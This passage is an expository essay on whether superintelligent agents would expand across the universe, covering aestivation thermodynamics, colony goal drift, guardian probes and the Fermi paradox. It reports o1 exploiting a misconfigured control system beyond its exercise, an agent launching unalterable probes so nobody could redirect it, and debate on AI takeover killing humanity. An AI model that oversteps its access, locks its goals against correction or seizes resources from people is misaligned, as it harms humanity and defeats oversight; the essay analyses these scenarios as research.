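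An agent that stops planning may miss a mistake that only a much larger calculation would reveal, but it can estimate how likely this is from how much its recent planning has helped. If the last thousand attempts to improve the timetable found nothing, the next is unlikely to find much. An agent with 20 billion galaxies, by contrast, should go on planning for much longer, because an improvement of one part in 10¹⁵ is worth two million solar systems.

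The railway system might also have idle computers and spare power, in which case it might keep checking indefinitely, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. But this wouldn't justify building more computers, let alone moving a star.

Competition could lead agents to seek more computation than they would otherwise want. Success in a contest often depends on having a better plan than the opponent, whose plan may also improve. Two agents that would each be content with a small computer might then keep building larger ones. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations whose goals have an upper limit might be common and content to stay at home, but they add that staying at home is risky if expansive civilisations are around.

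## Whether to compute now or wait for a colder universe

An agent with efficient computers might still get more computation from each joule by waiting to run them. The Landauer limit is proportional to absolute temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the number of erasures possible per joule, and the background radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an agent that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources early and use almost none of them until much later. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it to explain why we see no aliens.

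In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life in an ever-expanding universe could stretch its energy supply by hibernating. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman objected in 2000, among other things, that in some such universes a machine receives only a finite number of photons from the background radiation, so it eventually loses thermal contact with that radiation. Sandberg and colleagues think this problem disappears if the expansion keeps accelerating.

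### How cold, and how long

The temperature of the cosmic background radiation halves each time distances in the universe double. If distances double every 12 billion years, Ord's rate for the far future, the background will cool to 10⁻⁸ kelvins after 28 doublings, or about 340 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this will take 270 billion years, and that the background will reach its final temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins after 1.4 trillion years. At Ord's rate, it would reach that final temperature after 1.2 trillion years, so both dates are rough.

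The universe has a lowest temperature because accelerating expansion surrounds every place with a horizon that, in theory, gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature. Once the background is colder than that radiation, an agent gains nothing by waiting longer. If there were no lowest temperature, an agent that always gained by waiting would never compute anything, a problem Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

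An agent might start computing well before the final date. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, most memory errors would come from quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Colder surroundings don't prevent this. The agent's hardware also won't last forever. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg explains that in a universe that keeps expanding at a temperature above zero, everything bound together eventually falls apart, because its particles can be arranged in vastly more ways far apart than together.

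Once the universe had cooled from 2.7 kelvins to its final temperature, an agent could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits per joule. It could then erase more bits with the mass-energy of the Earth than it could today with that of the whole observable universe.

This is an upper limit, because a computer also warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a spherical computer with a radius of about 160 million light years that runs on the ordinary matter of a supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters. The more slowly it uses its energy, the cooler it stays. The gain in the last column is relative to erasing bits at 2.7 kelvins.

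| Working temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Erasures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| near 10⁻³⁰ K | 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures for the warmest sphere, but their formula gives the figure in the table. That sphere is meant to use up its energy in 10³³ years because protons might decay soon afterwards. Nobody has seen a proton decay, but if protons do decay, the agent can't run the colder spheres long enough to use up their energy, and waiting multiplies the computation it can do by 360,000 instead of 10³⁰. The coldest sphere would also need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from each erasure.

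For an agent with a proportional utility function, even the smaller gain is worth as much as multiplying its territory by 360,000. The wait is also very short compared with the time the machine would then run. Starting early wastes energy, because a joule used ten doublings of the universe's scale too soon allows only about a thousandth as many erasures. A high discount rate would rule out waiting, but an agent that discounts by the time it experiences could switch itself off until the universe is colder.

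These dates assume that dark energy stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no horizon radiation, and the agent could keep waiting until its own heat or the decay of matter set a limit. If the universe instead tore apart or collapsed, the agent would have to finish computing before then, and the background would warm again before a collapse.

### What an erasure uses up

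Bennett and colleagues replied in 2019 that erasure uses up negentropy, not energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature, so an agent gains nothing by saving its negentropy until the universe is colder.

Their argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics. A computer collects its errors in a memory, which fills with random bits. Clearing N of these bits adds at least N bits of entropy somewhere else. Suppose that entropy can go only into the background radiation. The background is already at maximum entropy for its energy, so it can take in more entropy only by taking in heat, at least *kT* ln 2 per bit at temperature *T*. This is Landauer's limit, and under this assumption a colder background does let the agent clear more bits with each joule.

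Bennett and colleagues built a simple model in which Sandberg and colleagues are right. The agent has a store that can supply a lot of work but absorb almost no entropy, so all the entropy has to go into the background. They argue that the present universe is very different from this model because it is full of things that are out of equilibrium with one another, such as hot stars and cold planets. An agent can move entropy into these things until they reach the maximum entropy their energy allows.

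Suppose an agent owns two bodies, one at 400 kelvins and one at 100, and that each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. If the agent lets them touch, heat flows until both are at 250 kelvins, and the agent has gained nothing. If it instead puts an ideal heat engine between them, the engine can power a machine that clears the memory and pushes the entropy into the colder body. The bodies again end at 250 kelvins, since no energy has left them, but their entropy has risen by

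1,000 × ln(250²/(400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin.

Dividing this by *k* ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The calculation doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so the result will be the same in a trillion years.

### When waiting still pays

The two bodies are now useless to each other, but they are still much warmer than space. If the agent runs an engine between them and the background, the number of bits it can erase is

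N = (C/(*k* ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)),

where C is their combined heat capacity, T_R is their temperature and T is that of the background. If C stays at 2,000 joules per kelvin, this gives 1.8 × 10²⁸ erasures today and 5.2 × 10³⁶ when the background is at 10⁻⁸ kelvins. For this second stage, Bennett and colleagues agree that the agent should wait.

Using the first stage early doesn't reduce the number of bits the agent can erase in the second. If the agent had kept its bodies at 400 and 100 kelvins until space was cold, it could have erased only 4.7 × 10²⁵ more bits at the end, exactly the number it would have given up by waiting. In the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson compares this to savings with no penalty for early withdrawal.

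The agent must not let heat escape into the background too soon. If it ran its engine continuously as space cooled, it would get hardly any more than the 1.8 × 10²⁸ erasures it could have today. Each small step of cooling allows a number of extra erasures proportional to the square of the step. Halving the size of the steps doubles the number of rounds of erasing, but each round yields only a quarter as much, so the total number of extra erasures halves. That total approaches zero as the steps shrink towards zero.

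According to Bennett and colleagues, an agent has no reason to delay its erasures until it controls all accessible matter well enough to stop heat from leaking within that matter or into the background. It must also have used up every difference within that matter, so that everything has the same temperature.

Even then, it could postpone the wait by building insulated containers that hold only background radiation. The agent would control this finite body of radiation, so it could add entropy to it without losing track of the heat. The containers would have to be enormous, because the background holds only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per cubic metre. A container would have to be a cube about 2,300 kilometres wide to absorb the 500,000 joules in the two bodies while the temperature of its radiation rose by about a fifth. But only the walls require matter, and larger containers need less wall per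 cubic metre.

Bennett and colleagues also correct Sandberg and colleagues' claim that cooling a computer below its surroundings wastes energy, so that the most efficient method is to connect it to the coldest place available. A refrigerator can in principle work reversibly, and the agent can recover the negentropy it used for cooling when it lets the computer warm up again. If the agent wants cold hardware to prevent errors, it can have it now.

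Large black holes are already far colder than space, as Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote. By Hawking's formula, a black hole with the mass of a billion suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvins, and it will stay colder than the background radiation for some 500 billion years. An agent that could erase bits at that temperature could erase about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many with the same energy as it could at today's background temperature, without waiting. Erasure would probably be very slow, though, because radiation with so little energy per bit has a wavelength much longer than the hole is wide.

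Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. The criticism looks right on the basic thermodynamics. It removes the reason for an agent to stay idle today, but leaves a reason to save heat for later. In the two-body example, nearly all of the erasures still come from the cold future.

It is uncertain how much of this later gain is real. Sandberg and colleagues and Bennett and colleagues both assume that the background radiation can absorb any amount of heat. Bennett's group warns that both arguments may fail if only a finite number of photon states are within reach. Heat would also pass into such thin radiation more and more slowly, and no insulation is perfect. The group therefore leaves open whether a more realistic model of the universe would give an agent any reason to wait.

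### Why both sides favour taking matter early

An agent that plans to compute in the distant future still has to collect its resources early. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical galaxy cluster will be isolated from all others after about 120 billion years, long before the background radiation cools to 10⁻⁸ kelvin. The agent would therefore expand rapidly first, then wait once it holds as much matter as it wants.

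In their reply, Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space is an additional incentive for an agent to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that are "thermalized and inert". Wherever a star shines into empty space or hot gas mixes with cold, negentropy that the agent could have used is lost, and only an agent that controls the matter can prevent this. Matter that has already reached equilibrium with its surroundings can't power anything, but it is still useful. A cold rock, for example, can become part of the wall of a container.

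This supports premise 1 because it identifies a use for matter that seemed to have none. Bennett and colleagues point out that their reasoning applies to any activity that uses up negentropy, not just computation. Their example is an agent that wants to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art and loses a little to friction with each movement. Sandberg and colleagues are more cautious about extending their own argument beyond computation. If an agent could turn energy directly into something it valued, without computing, the temperature of space might not matter to it.

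Waiting can also replace expansion. An agent whose utility is proportional to its computation wants both, because the gains multiply. If utility is instead the natural logarithm of computation, a 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting adds 69 units of utility, while going from one galaxy to 20 billion adds 24. If such an agent can get the full gain from waiting, and expansion would put that gain at risk, it may do better to stay in its own galaxy and wait. With the smaller, 360,000-fold gain, waiting adds only 13 units, so expansion is better.

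### Why a quiet agent need not be a modest one

Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping agent to leave machines behind to guard the territory it has taken. These machines would stop invaders from using the matter there and stop parts of the agent's own civilisation from starting early. They might also prevent any young civilisation in the territory from launching self-replicating probes. 80,000 Hours, in its summary of a podcast episode with Sandberg, imagines local outposts that we wouldn't notice until we broke their rules.

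The guards would need very little equipment. Some would fail over billions of years, but the agent can keep spare copies. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system can have a nonzero chance of lasting forever if its number of backups keeps growing, even if only with the logarithm of time. The proof leaves out physical limits such as proton decay, which matter only on timescales much longer than the wait.

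Hanson doubts that an agent could safely be so inactive, because it would have to watch for attacks and be ready to respond. He agrees that it might run its computers slowly to save negentropy, but thinks it would want to start them as soon as possible. Such an agent could still be hard to see, since a computer that wastes little negentropy gives off little heat.

An agent's power use is therefore a poor guide to how much it owns. The sphere that works at 10⁻⁸ kelvins would run on 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large power station and about a thousandth of what humanity uses now. Yet its owner would control all the matter in a supercluster, leaving none for anyone else.

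## Reasons to stay close together or hold back

An agent that took all the matter in a supercluster would find it very hard to govern. A signal takes 326 million years to cross a region 50 megaparsecs in radius, about the size of the giant computer that Sandberg and colleagues describe. An agent at the centre that sent a question to the edge would also wait 326 million years for the reply. So even an agent with an insatiable goal has to consider whether distant machines would keep serving that goal, and whether they might endanger what it already has.

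### Losing control of distant colonies

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) asked in *Outrunning the law* how groups in space would behave when one tries to police another. They assume that a group can turn any new resources into more industry and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Under these assumptions, any group of reasonable size can escape fairly easily. A police ship at 0.99*c* needs ten years to catch a fugitive who left a year earlier at 0.9*c*. If the fugitive flies at 0.99*c* and the police at 0.999*c*, the chase lasts 110 years, and if dust limits both to the same speed, the police never catch up. Sandberg adds that a group with enough of a head start can escape permanently by settling where the others can no longer reach it.

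An agent that fears runaway colonies could refuse to launch any. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that a group could also expand in every direction to stop others from escaping, so the same fear could support either policy. Staying home protects the agent only if nobody else launches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a first mover could begin settling before others could intercept it.

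A colony can also become a rival without running away, because its goals may change. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns of ideological and technological drift. Two branches of a civilisation might meet again after a few million years, and the more advanced one might wipe out the other.

Copying errors are the easiest kind of drift to prevent. Suppose an agent's goals take up 10¹² bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing before a probe is ready to use it. A probe with a single copy would have about 1,000 wrong bits. If it carries nine copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, a mistake gets through only when at least five copies are wrong in the same place. The expected number of wrong bits per probe is then

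126 × (10⁻⁹)⁵ × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³¹.

Even with one probe for each of the 2 × 10²¹ reachable star systems, the chance that any probe has a single wrong bit is about one in four billion. This assumes that errors are independent and that probes repair their copies in flight, before errors build up.

Goals are also more likely to change over more generations. If each generation had a 1% chance of changing its goals, a lineage that crossed the Milky Way in 1,450 short hops would have about a one-in-two-million chance of arriving with its goals unchanged. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which needs at most three generations, the chance would be 97%.

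Neither remedy prevents a colony from changing its mind after it arrives. As a superintelligent colony learns more, its picture of the world may change, and a goal that refers to the world may then need translating. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goals for this reason. For example, two colonies that both want as much gold as possible might discover that what they had called atoms are patterns in something more basic. They would then have to decide which patterns count as gold, and they could decide differently even if they started from identical code, because they made their discoveries in a different order and couldn't consult each other. An agent can reduce this risk by finishing its study of physics before launching anything. A goal defined in purely mathematical terms, such as computing pi, also needs less translation than most.

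An agent with an insatiable goal still has reason to expand if its colonies' goals drift moderately. If a tenth of its colonies stop serving its goal and keep their star systems for themselves, it loses a tenth of what it would have gained. The losses from drift outweigh the gains from expansion only if a changed colony can do damage elsewhere.

### One colony that could destroy the rest

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses the possibility of triggering false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Nobody knows whether physics allows this. If it does, and billions of galaxies each contain millions of slowly diverging societies, Forethought regards it as a "statistical inevitability" that one will eventually go badly wrong.

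This worry can stop even an agent whose utility is proportional to its resources. Let *q* be the chance that any one colony destroys everything, and *N* the number of colonies. The expected number of systems the agent ends up with is about

*N* × e^(−*qN*),

which is highest when *N* = 1/*q*. If *q* is one in a trillion, the agent should settle a trillion systems, or ten galaxies, and leave the other 20 billion galaxies alone. It would then be accepting a 63% chance of losing everything. An agent whose utility rises only with the logarithm of *N* should stop at about 40 billion systems, less than half of one galaxy.

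The agent can respond by lowering *q*. Forethought proposes that every probe carry a guardian superintelligence, which would stop colonists from building such weapons and from launching any probe without a guardian. The guardian would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its system, since help from the next galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. If guardians reduced *q* to one in 10²⁴, the agent would no longer have any reason to stop under the formula, because only 2 × 10²¹ systems are within reach.

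Identical guardians would all share any flaw in their design. Forethought suggests making them differ, but concedes that having more designs makes it more likely that one is faulty. For an agent that wants only to expand, the shared flaw may be the smaller problem. A shared flaw with a 10% chance of ruining everything reduces the agent's expected number of systems by 10%, however many it settles, whereas the danger from independent flaws grows with every colony.

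The formula also overstates how permanent the damage would be. Once the expansion of space has separated the galaxy clusters, even light can't cross between them, so a disaster spreading at light speed in one can't reach the others. An agent might therefore guard its colonies strictly for the first 150 billion years and less strictly afterwards. If other civilisations exist that could trigger the same decay, staying at home removes only the agent's own contribution to the danger.

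### Goals that need contact

Some goals can't be divided among places that can't communicate. An agent might want a single mind whose parts all keep exchanging information with each other. If matter is spread evenly, the resources within a radius *R* grow as *R*³, but the number of times all the parts can exchange information in a given period falls as 1/*R*. If the mind's value is its resources multiplied by the number of exchanges, it grows as *R*², so the agent still wants more space. If the number of exchanges is first raised to the power *k*, the value scales as *R*^(3−*k*), and a smaller mind is better only when *k* is greater than 3. In the flat disc of a galaxy, where resources grow roughly as *R*², a smaller mind is better when *k* is greater than 2.

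A fixed deadline has a stronger effect. If every part must be able to reach every other within a day, the mind's radius can be at most 13 billion kilometres, about three times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. This limits only where the agent thinks, so it can still bring in matter from elsewhere. A sphere of that size could hold the mass of about four billion suns before it became a black hole, although the agent would have to use far less to keep the machinery working. The agent could also store fuel outside the sphere and bring it in as needed.

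Bringing matter home halves the maximum range. If distances double every 12 billion years, light can travel at most 17.3 billion light years, measured in today's distances. Anything that has to go out and come back can reach no more than half that far. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, and contains about 2.5 billion galaxies instead of 20 billion. The same limit applies to an agent that leaves matter where it is but needs at least one reply from every colony.

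Goals that require contact are an exception to the claim that more distant matter always helps. But an agent with such goals may still want to strip every galaxy from which it can bring something back.

### What a launch makes irreversible

*What to do in a vulnerable universe* argues that the first spacecraft sent to colonise another star would probably start an expansion that continues by itself, and that the separated branches would almost certainly diverge. An agent that might be mistaken about its goals or physics has a reason to postpone that first launch.

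If the agent has no rivals, it loses little by waiting. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its instructions for the probes contain a serious mistake, and a thousand years of thought would halve that chance. By waiting, the agent would lose about one part in five million of the galaxies within reach but raise its chance of launching with good instructions from 90% to 95%, so it should wait. Once it has nothing left to learn, it gains nothing by waiting, so this is only a reason to delay expansion.

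The agent may not have to wait to launch, either, because a radio message can overtake the probes. A probe travelling at 0.99*c* takes 1,010 million years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of space, a message sent up to ten million years after the launch will get there first. At 0.8*c* the agent would have 250 million years to decide. It could order the probes to land, build a receiver and do nothing else until instructions arrive. This works less well for the nearest stars, where the agent would have to send the message within about two weeks of launching a probe at 0.99*c*.

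A probe that obeys later messages is safe only if the sender is also safe, because someone who seized the transmitter at home could take over every colony still listening. Forethought finds a similar problem with updates to its guardians. If the rules are too easy to change, a rogue can change them, but if they are too hard to change, early mistakes become permanent.

It also matters whether the agent thinks its goals could be mistaken. Unlike uncertainty about physics, which affects every agent, this uncertainty affects only agents that can regard a new goal as an improvement. An agent built to treat its present goals as a first guess at what its developers want has good reason to keep its options open. The pi system has no doubt about its goal and would regard any change to it as damage to prevent. It might even launch its probes sooner, with instructions that can't be changed, so that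 nobody at home could redirect them.

Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might decline to develop a technology, all of which can apply to self-replicating probes. The singleton might have no use for them, or it might discount the future heavily. It might have a final value that requires it to abstain, or be bound by an earlier commitment that has become inconvenient. It might also doubt its own stability, and so avoid technologies that would help rebels or make a collapse more dangerous.

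Of the reasons to hold back, doubt about stability depends least on what the agent wants. A one-kilogram probe at 0.99*c* carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Anyone who can launch such probes can also fire them at targets at home. A singleton made up of many agents in uneasy agreement would therefore have good reason not to build launchers, while one that consists of a single well-organised mind would face much less risk of internal attack.

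### Theories of an inward turn

Several writers go further and expect advanced intelligence to choose to stop growing. The astronomer Milan Ćirković contrasts two extreme models. An "empire-state" expands without limit, while a "city-state" stays around its home star, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and focuses on making the best use of what it has. Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that the city-state is much more likely, although he admits that both models are oversimplified.

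His main argument is that a civilisation of machines or uploaded minds would lose the urge to colonise. Living things fill every available niche because natural selection favoured those that did, but such a civilisation would have no genes to pass on and no biological competitors. He thinks it inconsistent to explain human expansion by evolution and then expect the same behaviour from beings that evolution no longer shapes.

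This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to inherit an urge to explore. It doesn't affect the argument from instrumental convergence, which never relied on that urge. The pi system would send probes even though it has no wish for descendants, because more matter would help it compute. Ćirković suggests that minds might find a digital world, which they can shape as they please, more attractive than a physical one. Some surely would, but they would still need more hardware to make that world larger.

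Ćirković also argues that a civilisation needn't leave home even when its star dies, because the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times as much usable energy as the star's fusion does. This shows that it could stay, but not that it would gain by staying. He considers interstellar colonisation expensive, partly because he thinks European empires cost more than they brought in. But those empires had to rule and fight other people, which a probe landing on an empty asteroid would not have to do. The estimates by Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that launches would use a tiny share of the resources they could bring in. Ćirković's strongest practical point is that delay, limited bandwidth and noise make a large civilisation less efficient, though this applies mainly to goals that need contact between its parts.

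Ćirković defines an advanced civilisation as one already immune to most of the risks that could end it. By that definition, colonies have little value as insurance against extinction, which is a common reason to spread. An agent less sure of its safety would still want a few colonies.

*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which Ćirković wrote with Robert Bradbury, places the compact civilisation in the outer parts of the galaxy. Computers can work more efficiently in cold surroundings, so Ćirković and Bradbury expect civilisations devoted to processing information to move there. They assume that such civilisations come to care above all about information, an idea they take from the historian Steven Dick, who holds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Even if Dick is right, a civilisation could both improve its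 processing and do more of it. An agent that wanted the greatest total amount of computation could put its computers in the cold and fetch fuel from everywhere else.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, set out in a 2012 paper, describes a more extreme turn inwards. Smart holds that advanced civilisations develop towards ever smaller, denser and faster forms, much as an embryo develops towards an adult, and end up in something like a black hole. His evidence is a long trend from galaxies to planets to brains to microchips, each doing more in less space. Agents that want quick answers have reason to build compact machines. But a past trend doesn't show that an agent would give up distant matter it could still use, and an agent that wants paperclips has no use for extreme density.

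Fast thinking could keep an agent at home in another way, if the agent discounts the future by the time it experiences. An agent that thinks a million times faster than a human and discounts by 1% for each year it experiences would wait at most about 7,000 experienced years for a one-kilogram probe to win it a solar system. That is two and a half days by an outside clock, too little time for a probe to reach another star. The agent could avoid this problem by slowing its thinking or switching itself off during the flight, and an agent that doesn't discount wouldn't face it.

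Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed in 2022 that growth itself forces a change. They begin from the finding that the output and energy use of cities rise faster than their populations. If a civilisation of size *N* grows at a rate proportional to *N*^β, with β greater than 1, its size becomes infinite after a finite time,

*t* = 1/((β − 1)*g*),

where *g* is its initial growth rate. With β = 1.15 and growth of 2% a year, this happens after 333 years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the civilisation must either collapse or restart the process with a major innovation, and each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation that joins up into one global city eventually can't innovate fast enough. It then burns out, or it recognises the danger and chooses stability and well-being over growth.

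An agent can avoid this danger by growing more slowly. An expanding sphere of colonies couldn't sustain such fast growth anyway, because its volume increases only as the cube of time. An agent could hold its population and energy use steady at every star and still send a few probes to the next. Giving up expansion would be a separate choice, which a civilisation that valued well-being might make but the pi system wouldn't.

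A civilisation could decline even if it still wanted to expand. Ćirković's *Permanence* examines an idea from a novel by Karl Schroeder, in which intelligence is an adaptation like any other, kept only while it helps a species with unfamiliar problems. After millions of years on many worlds, the descendants of a starfaring species fit their surroundings so well that they no longer need tools, and unthinking descendants replace thinking ones. But this decline requires descendants that vary and compete for a very long time, and error-corrected copies don't do this. If selection did operate, the colonies that could still build spacecraft would be the ones to reach new systems.

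These theories describe things an advanced civilisation might do, but none gives a reason to stop that would persuade an agent with an open-ended goal, a low discount rate and reliable copies of itself.

### A little sunlight for the Earth

An agent might also hold back for the sake of others, if only by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) responds to some advocates of faster AI development, who argue that superintelligences will leave humanity alone because the Solar System is so big. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an agent that has enclosed the Sun to leave a hole for that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth gives him no reason to pay.

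Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humanity could trade for its sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each wants 30 of both, Freedonia needs 26 hours on its own and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, those totals fall to 25 and 45. But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing. If Freedonia could produce more by taking Sylvania's land than by trading with the Sylvanians, the law wouldn't protect them, just as it didn't protect horses when cars replaced them.

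Yudkowsky argues that an agent would want all the sunlight because developers will keep building more determined systems. They would count a system that took a one-kilowatt solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody as a failure. He cites o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer security exercise. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that it produces an unlimited appetite for resources, since getting the answer completed the task.

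The strongest opposing case accepts that an indifferent agent would take the sunlight, but doubts that an agent would be completely indifferent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this case in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against humanity would decide what the AI did. People would give up a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for humanity as a whole, for many things, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks that minds with messy preferences would probably care at least that much about the civilisation that made them.

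The table compares several losses an agent might have to accept. The delay is Christiano's rough guess at how much keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's early growth.

| What the agent gives up | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Sunlight that falls on the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light |
| 800 gigawatts, enough to power every human body | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's light |
| The whole Solar System | 5 × 10⁻²² of reachable star systems |
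| One month's delay in setting out | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of reachable galaxies |

An agent that will go on to other galaxies loses about 30 billion times as much by waiting a month as by giving up the Solar System forever. If its utility is proportional to the number of galaxies it gets, it would accept a month's delay for the sake of human survival even if it valued that survival at only about 2 parts in 100 billion of the value of the whole reachable universe.

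Soares gives two reasons why slight concern for humans might not be enough. First, he thinks that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit after it has reflected on its values is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. Second, an agent that cares about "something like humans" may prefer an altered version. People who wanted to protect nature, for example, might still remove the suffering of wild animals, which would change the nature they began with into something else. The second reason seems more serious, because an agent with a weak preference looks for the way to satisfy it that uses the fewest resources, and storing a recording of everyone's brain takes far fewer than sustaining a living planet.

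Soares adds that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another, so an agent would be safer without them. One participant in the discussion replied that the agent could assign several superintelligent police to every person and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%, but thinks indifference is one of the less likely causes. An early, weak system might kill people to win. Competing AI systems might wreck the Earth to gain a few days on each other, since a delay that hardly matters to a lone agent can decide a war. Or an AI might have a specific goal that people obstruct.

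Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about superintelligences that don't care about humanity, and it holds for them. Christiano disputes how many superintelligences would be indifferent to humanity, which depends on how training shapes their goals.

Neither answer makes much difference to expansion, since the agent can take everything else. Ćirković raises the wider ethical concern that colonists would contaminate or replace life on other worlds. If one star system in a thousand had life, an agent that shared this concern could leave those systems alone and lose 0.1% of the total. It would stay at home only if it objected to using lifeless matter or wanted to leave room for life that might appear later.

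### Norms that others may hold

An agent that cares about nobody may still have reason to consider what others want. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that the universe may contain much more powerful beings, such as older civilisations and the superintelligences they built, and that these beings may have agreed on norms. He thinks humans have moral and prudential reasons to create superintelligence that respects such norms. The prudential reasons could also influence an agent with no morals, if it expected to meet those beings or depend on them.

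Other agents could influence a superintelligence without ever meeting it, in two ways. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence may suspect it is living in a computer simulation run by another one, and adjust its behaviour to what the simulator might want. He also describes agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might help others because its helping is evidence that they are helping too. Christiano uses both ideas in his argument about the Earth. Humans who survived in some other part of reality could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to those that treat people kindly.

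Suppose an agent believes there is a chance *p* that it is in such a test, and that the reward for sparing the Earth is 1% of the reachable universe. If there is no test, sparing the Earth would lose it about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, so it would spare the Earth if *p* is above about one in 600 million. One objection is that someone might equally well be running tests that reward ruthlessness. Christiano partly answers this by arguing that beings in danger have a strong motive to reward kindness, while it is harder to see who would reward ruthlessness. Soares says that the reasoning about similar agents has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it closely.

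This reasoning works only when following a norm requires the agent to give up very little. A small chance of enforcement may be enough to make it leave inhabited worlds alone, but a norm against taking empty galaxies would require it to give up nearly everything. Even if it expected the entire reachable universe as its reward, it would obey only if it thought it was more likely than not being tested. It would also have to know what the norm was, and civilisations that had filled their own galaxies would be unlikely to forbid expansion.

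## What the absence of visible expansion shows

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning aliens. The disc of the Milky Way is about 10 billion years old, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a civilisation would need between 1 and 100 million years to spread through the galaxy. An older civilisation that wanted to spread would therefore have had time to cover the galaxy many times over. If superintelligent systems tend to expand whatever their goals, and some have arisen elsewhere, astronomers might be able to see the results.

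The most promising sign of expansion is waste heat, which machines at ordinary temperatures radiate as infrared light. A galaxy full of solar collectors would look dim in visible light and very bright in the infrared.

### A survey of 100,000 galaxies

The largest search for such galaxies uses data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. An early paper on the project, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), starts from the idea that intelligent life can "approach physical limits" in its energy supply.

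Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, began with 202,851 sources that looked too wide to be single stars. They filtered out faulty detections, nearby gas clouds and stars, then inspected images of the remaining 75,846. They estimate that about 100,000 galaxies appeared large enough for the survey to detect if they were full of warm machinery. They then modeled each galaxy as a mixture of old stars and alien waste heat to calculate the largest share of its starlight that machines could be absorbing.

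None of the 100,000 galaxies that Griffith and colleagues examined had more than 85% of its starlight turned into warm waste heat. The share could be above 50% in 50 of them, but these are probably galaxies where dust around young stars absorbs the light, although the team hadn't checked this rigorously. The result implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in 100,000 such galaxies contain anyone who converts more than 85% of the starlight this way.

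The survey is weaker evidence about agents that use energy slowly. If an agent got its energy from something other than starlight, the limit on its power use would be 5.7 times the power of the galaxy's starlight. An agent that fed its stars into black holes one by one, releasing 42% of their mass as energy, would stay under that limit if it took more than about a trillion years. The survey is therefore evidence against agents that use up galaxies quickly, but a slower agent could control an entire galaxy without appearing in the results.

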